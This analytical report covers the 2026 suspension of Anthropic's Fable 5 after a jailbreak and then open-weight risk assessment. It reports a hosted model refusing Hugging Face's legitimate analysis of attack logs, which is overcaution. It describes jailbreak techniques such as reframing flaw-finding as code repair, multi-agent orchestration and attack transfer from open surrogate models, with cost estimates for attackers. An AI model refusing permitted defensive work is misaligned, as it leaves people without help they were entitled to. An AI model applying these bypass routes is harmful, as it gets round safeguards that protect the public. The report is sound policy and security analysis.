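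Anthropic says the government gave it 90 minutes on June 12 to take both models down. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that evening.

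On June 26 the Commerce Department let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The government's grounds

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It did cite legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies as one allowing interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security and another covering items at unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm considers it novel to treat remote use of a model as an export, because the Commerce Department had long held that remote use of cloud software was not one.

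David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave a fuller explanation the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

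Officials were therefore concerned with what the model behind the guardrails could do, which was more than any other public model could, while Anthropic was concerned with what the researchers had got out of it. The bypass added a great deal if it gave access to everything Mythos can do, but nothing if it only produced answers that other models give freely.

Officials may have had other evidence. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a report that they suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. The basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. In the answers S&P Global (2026) reported,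 he did not say what the evaluation had found.

### What the bypass produced

Katie Moussouris, founder of the consultancy Luta Security, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked three Claude models to review code for security problems, using open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to repair the code instead. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs through several manual steps.

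A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for a way in. Moussouris does not think this makes the request a jailbreak. Defenders do this finding, fixing and testing every day, and she argued that Anthropic could not block that work without making the model worse at defense.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same work to other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. It tried eight models on the exploit demonstration, and all of them reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

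Anthropic's conclusion does not depend on Kimi K2.7, which attracted attention because it is open and Chinese. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were already publicly available, so the bypass would have added nothing even without an open model. Kimi K2.7 matters more to what the suspension could achieve. The government could in principle have restricted the American models too, but export controls cannot reach open-weight and foreign models, as Moussouris pointed out.

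The comparison used a task that was too easy to separate the models. If Haiku 4.5 can write the exploit, the exploit doesn't show how much more Fable 5 could do. Some of the flaws were also public knowledge, so the models may have seen them in training. Officials had reason to fear that the same request, applied to harder code, would uncover flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic puts that ability in a high-risk category that it tries to block. It says that the bypass exposed no such ability, but its published results cover only the flaws in Amazon's report. A better test would use code with flaws that Mythos 5 finds and Kimi K2.7 misses, and check whether Fable 5 reveals them when asked to repair the code.

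### Who vouches for the comparison

Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a great deal at stake. It had filed to go public, investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, and its best product was offline. Its announcement does not give the number of flaws or how many attempts each model needed. The attempts matter because a model that succeeds on the fiftieth try is a poorer substitute than one that succeeds on the first.

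Moussouris is the closest to an independent witness. Anthropic chose her, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Her description supports Anthropic's claim that the technique was simple and the work defensive, but she does not report running the other models on Amazon's code.

Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the letter listed GPT-5.5, two Claude models and Kimi K2.7 as able to do the same things. But Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories had not yet read the paper. Their daily work with those models is useful evidence of what the models can do, but the signatories could not vouch for Anthropic's results.

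The other parties had interests as well. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so raising the alarm went against its financial interest. That is a reason to take its researchers' concern seriously. Their finding and Anthropic's comparison can both be correct, since a real gap in the safeguards may give attackers nothing valuable.

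Anthropic's claim about these particular outputs is probably right. It is specific and fits Moussouris's description, and the tasks were ordinary for models of that generation. But this is a single, unrepresentative case. Amazon's researchers found the bypass within two days of the launch, and the bypasses people find first tend to be the easy ones. A jailbreak that took months to develop might expose much more.

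AISI's findings on the same model were potentially more serious. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, as writing that the team had developed a jailbreak within a few hours of getting access, and that it drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of an attack in which the model used tools. Anthropic's comparison with Kimi K2.7 did not cover those outputs.

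### A separate claim by a well-known jailbreaker

Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said on X that he had also jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes screenshots with information on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny said he had obtained this information by coordinating several AI agents.

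Anthropic rejected the claim. It said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information that was already public. It also said he had only persuaded the model to keep talking after it refused, which does not affect the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. It added that a wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had got dangerous material past the classifiers.

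Anthropic made the same argument about public information when it discussed Amazon's bypass, but the evidence is weaker this time because the company named no other models that it had tested on the same requests. The point about classifiers is stronger, because refusals are usually much easier to overcome than classifiers, and screenshots of harmless or general answers don't show that anyone has got past the classifiers.

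### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic still acted on Amazon's report. Before the controls ended, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company says CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the suspension.

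When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's test, so the block may not hinder an attacker looking for flaws like those in Amazon's report unless Opus 4.8 refuses too. The block can only make a difference on harder flaws, where Fable 5's extra ability matters, but it also keeps honest programmers from using that ability.

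Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it gives no rate. Even a low rate could matter because so few of these requests come from attackers. If, hypothetically, 10 of every million requests to repair code were malicious and the classifier wrongly blocked 1% of the others, it would block about 10,000 harmless requests to stop 10 malicious ones. That might be worthwhile if the 10 would have led to serious attacks, but not if the attackers could get the same answer from Kimi K2.7.

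Moussouris had predicted that the behavior could not meaningfully be fixed. She was wrong if she meant that no filter could catch it, but she was right that catching it would hamper defenders. After the model returned, she complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that attackers had kept their open and foreign models throughout the suspension, while most defenders would never qualify for Mythos 5 and now had a more restricted Fable 5.

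### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

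An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the points:

total = *G* + *B* + *W* + *D*, provided that *G* is above zero

*G* is capability gain, *B* is breadth, *W* is ease of weaponization and *D* is discoverability. If *G* is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad, easy to weaponize or well known it is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Assessors can't lower that level, but they can raise it, for example if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

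Anthropic called Amazon's bypass minor. Applying the draft criteria to the published facts gives the following result.

| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | Above zero, because it worked on several flaws |
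| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and prompting skill an attack then takes | Moderate, because the request was plain but the scripts took manual work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Full score, because the press described it |

The bypass scores CJS-0, and the last three rows don't count. They would count if somebody showed that the same request could reveal even slightly more than other models can. If each of those rows had a hypothetical score of 2, raising the capability gain from 0 to 1 would raise the total from 0 to 7. The scale can therefore settle the June dispute only if both sides first agree on the capability gain, which is what they disagreed about.

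*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two clearer examples from Anthropic. A public prompt that switches off safety behavior across many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, and help with a database attack that common tutorials already teach gets CJS-0.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* objects that a scale run by the companies whose models it grades will lack credibility. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had complained that developers grade jailbreak reports by opaque rubrics. Publishing the criteria makes the grading less opaque, but developers still grade their own models, and capability gain is the score they would most like to keep low. Resilient Cyber also points out that the criteria leave out where the model is deployed. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service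 chatbot.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, vary it and test it on models from several companies. Such testing would have addressed the main weakness of Anthropic's comparison. One of the think tank's four criteria is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a conversation or a long autonomous task. AISI's jailbreak would rank higher on depth than a bypass that yields a single answer.

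### A score that falls as open models improve

A jailbreak's capability gain depends on when it is assessed, because the gain is measured against existing tools, which include open models. If a jailbreak had led Fable 5 to write complete exploits in June, when almost no other model could, its capability gain would have been high. By August the gain would have been smaller, because the open model GLM-5.3 could also write some complete exploits. It would not have been zero, because GLM-5.3 was still well behind Mythos 5 at this task. If open models keep trailing closed ones in hacking ability by as much as they do now, a high score might last only about half a year.

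Fable 5 would not have changed in that time, and an exploit written with its help would do as much damage as before. By the substitution argument, a falling score is a sensible reason for a provider to spend less effort fixing an old jailbreak, but it is not evidence that attacks have become less likely. They may have become more likely, because the same help would now be available from a model that nobody monitors.

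Assessors also have to choose the right open model for the comparison. Attackers can remove an open model's refusals, so testing one with its refusals intact would overstate the jailbreak's value. Counting an open model as equal after one success in many attempts would understate it.

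## Risk assessments: open release and spending on safeguards

The central question in the June dispute was what attackers gained beyond the help they could already get. A developer faces the same question before publishing a model's weights, and the usual method for answering it dates from early 2024.

### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models and older technologies such as web search. It was written in response to studies that showed an open model could do something dangerous but didn't check whether people could already do it another way. For example, an open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but people can also find such information on the internet.

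Their framework has six steps. The middle column below summarizes how they applied it to the automated search for software flaws. The last column applies it to jailbreaking hosted models, which was not among the seven kinds of misuse they surveyed.

| Step | Searching for software flaws (2024) | Jailbreaking hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers or states look for flaws to exploit | Someone builds or practices a jailbreak on an open model |
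| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | Query-only searches and handwritten prompts already work |
| Existing defenses | Layered security and bug bounties | Refusal training, classifiers and bans |
| Evidence of marginal risk | No known cases involving open models | Weak for gradients, stronger for private practice |
| Ease of new defenses | Defenders can use the same models | Providers can retest and patch hosted models |
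| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Nobody has measured transfer to specialized classifiers |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person. They also reviewed seven earlier studies and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. None of those six could show on its own that open models had added to the risk, though this did not make them wrong.

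The judgment about software flaws was out of date within three years, because by August 2026 the open model GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits. The assumption about access also looks weaker, since defenders lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June while attackers could still use every open model.

Kapoor and colleagues did not intend the framework to settle whether to release a model. It does not weigh benefits against risks, account for the downsides of withholding a model or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. An assessor can use different baselines, such as offering the same model through an API, but that comparison has to include how often the API's safeguards fail.

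### NTIA's three conditions

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a report on open models from the Commerce Department. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, collected 332 public comments and published its findings the following July. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- Open weights make the risk greater than closed weights would.
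- The risk is greater than the risk from other technologies and from smaller AI models.
- Future open models would add to the risk from those already public.

The second condition excludes much of the research on transferred attacks. NTIA focused on models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and gives models with fewer than 10 billion as an example of what it excludes. The surrogate models used in TAO-Attack and UltraBreak had 7 billion, so if a larger model gave attackers the same help as these surrogates, that help would not count against the larger model.

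NTIA briefly considered attacks on closed models. It warned that experiments on open weights can reveal ways to exploit closed models, because open models are easier to manipulate and can share properties with closed ones. As an example, it cited a jailbreak that it said worked on Llama 2, GPT-4 and Claude. This was apparently the 2023 GCG attack, which hardly ever worked on Claude 2. NTIA did not estimate how much risk such attacks add. It also left open how the risk of jailbreaking future closed models for weapons information compares with the risk of modifying open ones.

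NTIA found too little evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out restricting them later. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, including the lag between closed and open models. It also warned that proof that a model was too dangerous to release may arrive only after its release, because researchers mostly study models that are already public.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

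Developers had often assessed open models by testing how well they refused harmful requests, which is a poor measure of risk because anyone can remove those refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers instead tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before its release in August 2025, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch.

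They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with harmful requests, which cut refusals to almost zero without reducing general ability. For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols in which o3 had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

The comparison models were o3 and three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology comparison used a version of o3 that does not refuse.

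| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biological knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, averaged | About equal | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
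| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities available from open models but did not substantially advance them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that models were already close in performance, with gpt-oss-120b scoring only 1.2 points below o3 on one biology test and DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 doing about as well.

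The conclusion about biology is fairly convincing because the comparison probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added. OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models, so their worst-case abilities were probably higher than their scores. The hacking results show that gpt-oss was not very dangerous in absolute terms, but they don't show how much risk it added, because they include no other open models for comparison. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but not for an intruder trying to stay hidden.

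### What release assessments leave out

OpenAI measured only direct misuse, meaning what someone could do with gpt-oss itself. It did not test whether gpt-oss would help people jailbreak other models, and its method could not have detected this. OpenAI used the version of o3 without refusals to represent what attackers could already get by jailbreaking o3 or splitting up their requests. The result would have been the same even if gpt-oss had made o3 much easier to jailbreak, because that version had no refusals to bypass.

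That assumption also makes an open model look safer. This is fair if attackers can jailbreak the hosted model without help, because they then have little need for the open one. But if they need an open model to jailbreak the hosted one, the assessment counts part of the harm from open models as a reason not to worry about them.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues later found evidence of the omitted risk. They developed 40 conversations using gpt-oss-120b as a practice target, and 28 of them worked on GPT-5. The open model may have helped only a little, since another attack did at least as well by querying GPT-5 directly, but a release assessment could have tested how much it helped.

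The areas described in a newer assessment also don't include attacks on other developers' models. The AI company Thinking Machines hired outside testers to examine its open model Inkling in three areas, all concerning what Inkling itself would do: conversations with vulnerable users, help with weapons and hacking, and signs of scheming or sabotage. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open models and, where safeguards were the issue, none meaningfully weaker than those models' safeguards. The company also adversarially fine-tuned versions of Inkling, as OpenAI had done with its model.

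Tse and colleagues propose matching the amount of testing to a model's ability. A model that surpasses the closed frontier would get the most intensive evaluation and outside audits, one at the frontier would get standardized tests, and one well below it would get a simplified check. This makes sense for direct misuse but suits surrogates less well. A good surrogate has to resemble its target and be about as hard to break, and a fairly weak model might do both.

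An experiment could measure the missing quantity, the marginal uplift an unreleased open model would give attackers. Two teams with equal budgets would attack the same hosted model. Both would have every existing open model, but only one would also have the unreleased model. The marginal uplift would be the difference in the teams' cost per jailbreak.

### When a surrogate would pay for itself

Until someone runs that experiment, a simple calculation shows where a surrogate could matter. Suppose each finished attack costs *s* to build on a surrogate and test on the hosted model, and works with probability *t*. The attacker then expects to pay *s*/*t* for one that works. If the cheapest route without open models costs *C*, the surrogate saves money when

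*t* > *s* / *C*

Computing time is cheap. A TAO-Attack search on a small surrogate takes a little under an hour on one data-center processor, and such a processor rented for $1.80 an hour in 2024, according to Kapoor and colleagues. If a search on a larger surrogate costs ten times as much, the total with testing is roughly $20.

Random search broke Grok 4.5 for an average of $58 in FAR.AI's audit. At $20 per attempt, developing attacks on an open-weight surrogate would save money only if more than 34% of them worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok. Gradient attacks have had a much lower success rate against recent hosted models.

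The audit found no way to break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than about $14,200. With *C* at that level, one successful attack in 710 would be enough to make a surrogate worthwhile. Weak transfer can therefore still matter, since even a 1% transfer rate would make a surrogate well worth having against a model this hard to break.

The transfer experiments are far too small to rule out a success rate of one in 710. By the same rule as for a bounty with no finds, roughly 2,100 independent attacks would all have to fail before that rate became unlikely. Cui and colleagues tested only one universal image on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The true rate could also be zero. Attacks built on the same surrogate may all fail for the same reason, and if so, building more of them would not help.

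The threshold is higher if attackers have a cheaper route. AISI's automated search cost $330 in queries, and a surrogate's attacks would have to work 6% of the time to match that price. But few attackers could run the search's 660,000 queries without losing accounts, so it would cost most of them much more.

### Four ways to spend on safeguards

A provider can spend money on better classifiers, stricter account monitoring, secrecy about its safeguards or faster patching. Which of these helps most depends on the route attackers take.

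The example below uses AISI's 660,000 queries and the earlier invented account costs. Half the queries raise a flag, and a $5 account lasts for 100 flags. The search then costs $16,830. A surrogate attack costs $20 to build and takes eight test queries, all flagged. If 1% of these attacks work, which is a generous assumption, a working one costs $2,040. Either jailbreak yields 1,000 answers before the provider patches it.

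| Provider's change | 1,000 answers by query-only search | 1,000 answers using a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16,830 | $2,040 |
| Classifier that doubles the queries needed and halves transfer | $33,660 | $4,080 |
| Accounts that cost $50 and last for 10 flags | $1.65 million | $6,000 |
| Secrecy that halves transfer | $16,830 | $4,080 |
| Patching twice as fast | $33,660 | $4,080 |

These figures leave out skilled labor, which could cost more than everything else combined. They are useful for comparing the measures but not for predicting what an attacker would pay.

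*Account monitoring* has the largest effect if attacks built on surrogates never work, because every attacker must then pay the price in the middle column. If 1% of these attacks work, attackers use surrogates because that is cheaper, and stricter monitoring only triples their costs. The marginal uplift from open models then rises from about $15,000 to more than $1.6 million, even though attackers are worse off. Knowing the transfer rate would therefore help a provider decide how much to spend on monitoring, and the provider could measure it on its own classifiers.

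Better classifiers make both attack routes harder, so they are a safer investment when the transfer rate is unknown. They produce the flags that account monitoring relies on, but they also block some honest customers.

*Secrecy* about a classifier's weights does not protect against a search like AISI's, which relies only on whether the provider blocked each attempt. It does help against surrogates, because without it attackers could work on the classifier itself instead of a stand-in. Mistral has released an open classifier, Shieldstral, and says it matches models seven times its size, according to The Next Web. Open classifiers are valuable to small companies that could not build their own, but attackers can study them in private.

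Companies have less reason to keep their defense methods secret. If the best-defended companies had concealed how their defenses work, weaker providers would find it harder to catch up. The sensible compromise is to publish methods and test results but keep the classifier's weights private.

*Faster patching* shortens the useful life of every jailbreak, however the attacker found it. The benefit could be larger than the table indicates if one patch also stops similar jailbreaks, or smaller if a small change is enough to get a blocked jailbreak working again. Patching also depends on finding out about jailbreaks, so some of the benefit of spending on bounties and on investigating flags is that it makes patching possible.

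A provider whose model can be broken for $58 should install the input and output filters its competitors already use before considering any of this. In its launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI argues that attackers will move to the weakest capable model, and suggests that governments buy only AI systems that meet a minimum standard of protection. A provider with strong safeguards gains less from improving them further while attackers can get similar help elsewhere.

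Developers of open models have fewer options. Casper and colleagues warn that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only make this harder. Removing dangerous material before training is one of the more promising methods. One filter they describe used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model and greatly reduced the model's knowledge of dangerous biology, though it also removed many harmless documents. But when OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, it saw no clear effect.

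A developer can also release a model in stages, offering it through an API first and watching for unexpected uses. Other companies could use that period to practice attacks on it and retest their own safeguards before the weights become public. Casper and colleagues caution that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open models.

### Irreversible release and blocked defenders

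AISI argues for caution because a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, ban users, improve safeguards when somebody finds a weakness, or withdraw the model. AISI also lists benefits, including private use, versions that no provider can alter, and safety research that requires weights, some of which AISI does itself.

SaferAI's Henry Papadatos takes a more restrictive view. He told TechCrunch that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", The Next Web reports. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 never refused, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that the testers could not finish the hacking part.

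That last result also illustrates the opposing argument, because a model that refuses testers may refuse defenders too. In July 2026, an autonomous agent that OpenAI was testing accidentally attacked Hugging Face and accessed some of its datasets and credentials. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng (2026) recounts that Hugging Face asked a commercially hosted model to analyze logs of the attack's tens of thousands of automated actions, but the model refused on safety grounds. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so it did not have to send stolen credentials and other sensitive data to another company.

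Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, takes this as evidence that open models make cyber defense easier and increase safety overall. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital needs longer to change its defenses.

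The incident is good evidence that guardrails can obstruct defenders when they most need help, but weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models. A hosted model with fewer restrictions for verified security teams could also have read the logs, although Hugging Face would have had to share them with its provider. Reading logs also does not require a model that can build exploits. Papadatos could accept Ng's example and still object to releasing a model with the abilities of Mythos 5.

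Both sides also have commercial interests. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and Ng accuses closed developers of using safety fears to lobby against open competitors. Neither side's case depends much on whether open models help people jailbreak closed ones. They mainly disagree about direct use of open models, where the evidence that open models matter is stronger.

### How US and EU rules treat open models

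The EU's AI Act partly exempts open models, as Kapoor and colleagues noted. Developers that publish a general-purpose model under a free license can skip some documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk." The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate and reduce the risks whether or not the weights are open.

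The United States has relied mainly on voluntary measures. The Next Web reported that reviews under a new White House framework covered hacking risks in certain closed models but not yet in open ones. An August 2026 Tech Policy Press article argues that the framework should cover open models too, because a developer's duty to reduce foreseeable risks should not depend on a business decision to publish the weights.

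An industry letter of July 24 opposed proposals to go further, urging policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* reports that more than 270 organizations had signed it by August 3, according to Microsoft, which hosts the letter. Days after the letter appeared, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) described an argument in Silicon Valley over whether to ban Chinese open models.

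A ban would be hard to enforce against people who already have copies. NTIA also noted that the First Amendment might protect publishing weights, as it has protected some open-source software. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

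*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of policy in the EU, US, UK and China, found no commonly adopted standard for when to release an advanced model openly. Developers decide for themselves, as Transformer's article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out.

### What one developer's restraint can achieve

If comparable weights are already public, withholding another model changes little for an attacker. NTIA made this point about countries, arguing that American restrictions will not remove the risk if other countries keep releasing capable models. But the same reasoning would justify almost every release, and both OpenAI's researchers and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warn that small additions to the risk can add up.

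The arithmetic is simple. If *C*₀ is an attacker's cost with no open models and *C*ₙ is the cost after *n* releases, then

*C*₀ − *C*ₙ = (*C*₀ − *C*₁) + (*C*₁ − *C*₂) + … + (*C*ₙ₋₁ − *C*ₙ)

Suppose ten releases each lower the cost of an attack by $100, together taking it from $1,200 to $200. A marginal-risk test that allows each release to lower the cost by up to $150 would pass all ten, even though together they cut the cost to a sixth. A limit on absolute risk would account for the combined effect, which is why OpenAI's researchers recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

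The first developer to release a model with a new ability has the most influence over when attackers get it, but withholding the model delays them only until another developer releases an equivalent. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and by the end of July Moonshot's Kimi K3 had gone further on AISI's simulated network. Withholding GLM-5.2 would have given defenders another month or two. That could have helped if they used the time to fix flaws, but a longer delay would require an agreement among several developers or a law that binds them.

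Jailbreaking may be an exception, because two equally capable open models may not be equally useful for practicing attacks on a closed model. In tests by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, attacks transferred better between the two gpt-oss models than from Llama or Qwen. If GPT-5 resembles gpt-oss-120b in the same way, a Chinese model with the same test scores as gpt-oss-120b would not fully replace it for practicing attacks on GPT-5. The advantage of gpt-oss-120b may be small, though, since the same conversations worked equally well on Gemini 3 Flash.

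A company that sells a hosted model should therefore be most careful about releasing the weights of a closely related model. It would also have a commercial reason to be careful, since its own product would be the easiest to attack. Before release, the company could test the risk by developing attacks on the open model and trying them on the hosted one with its classifiers on.
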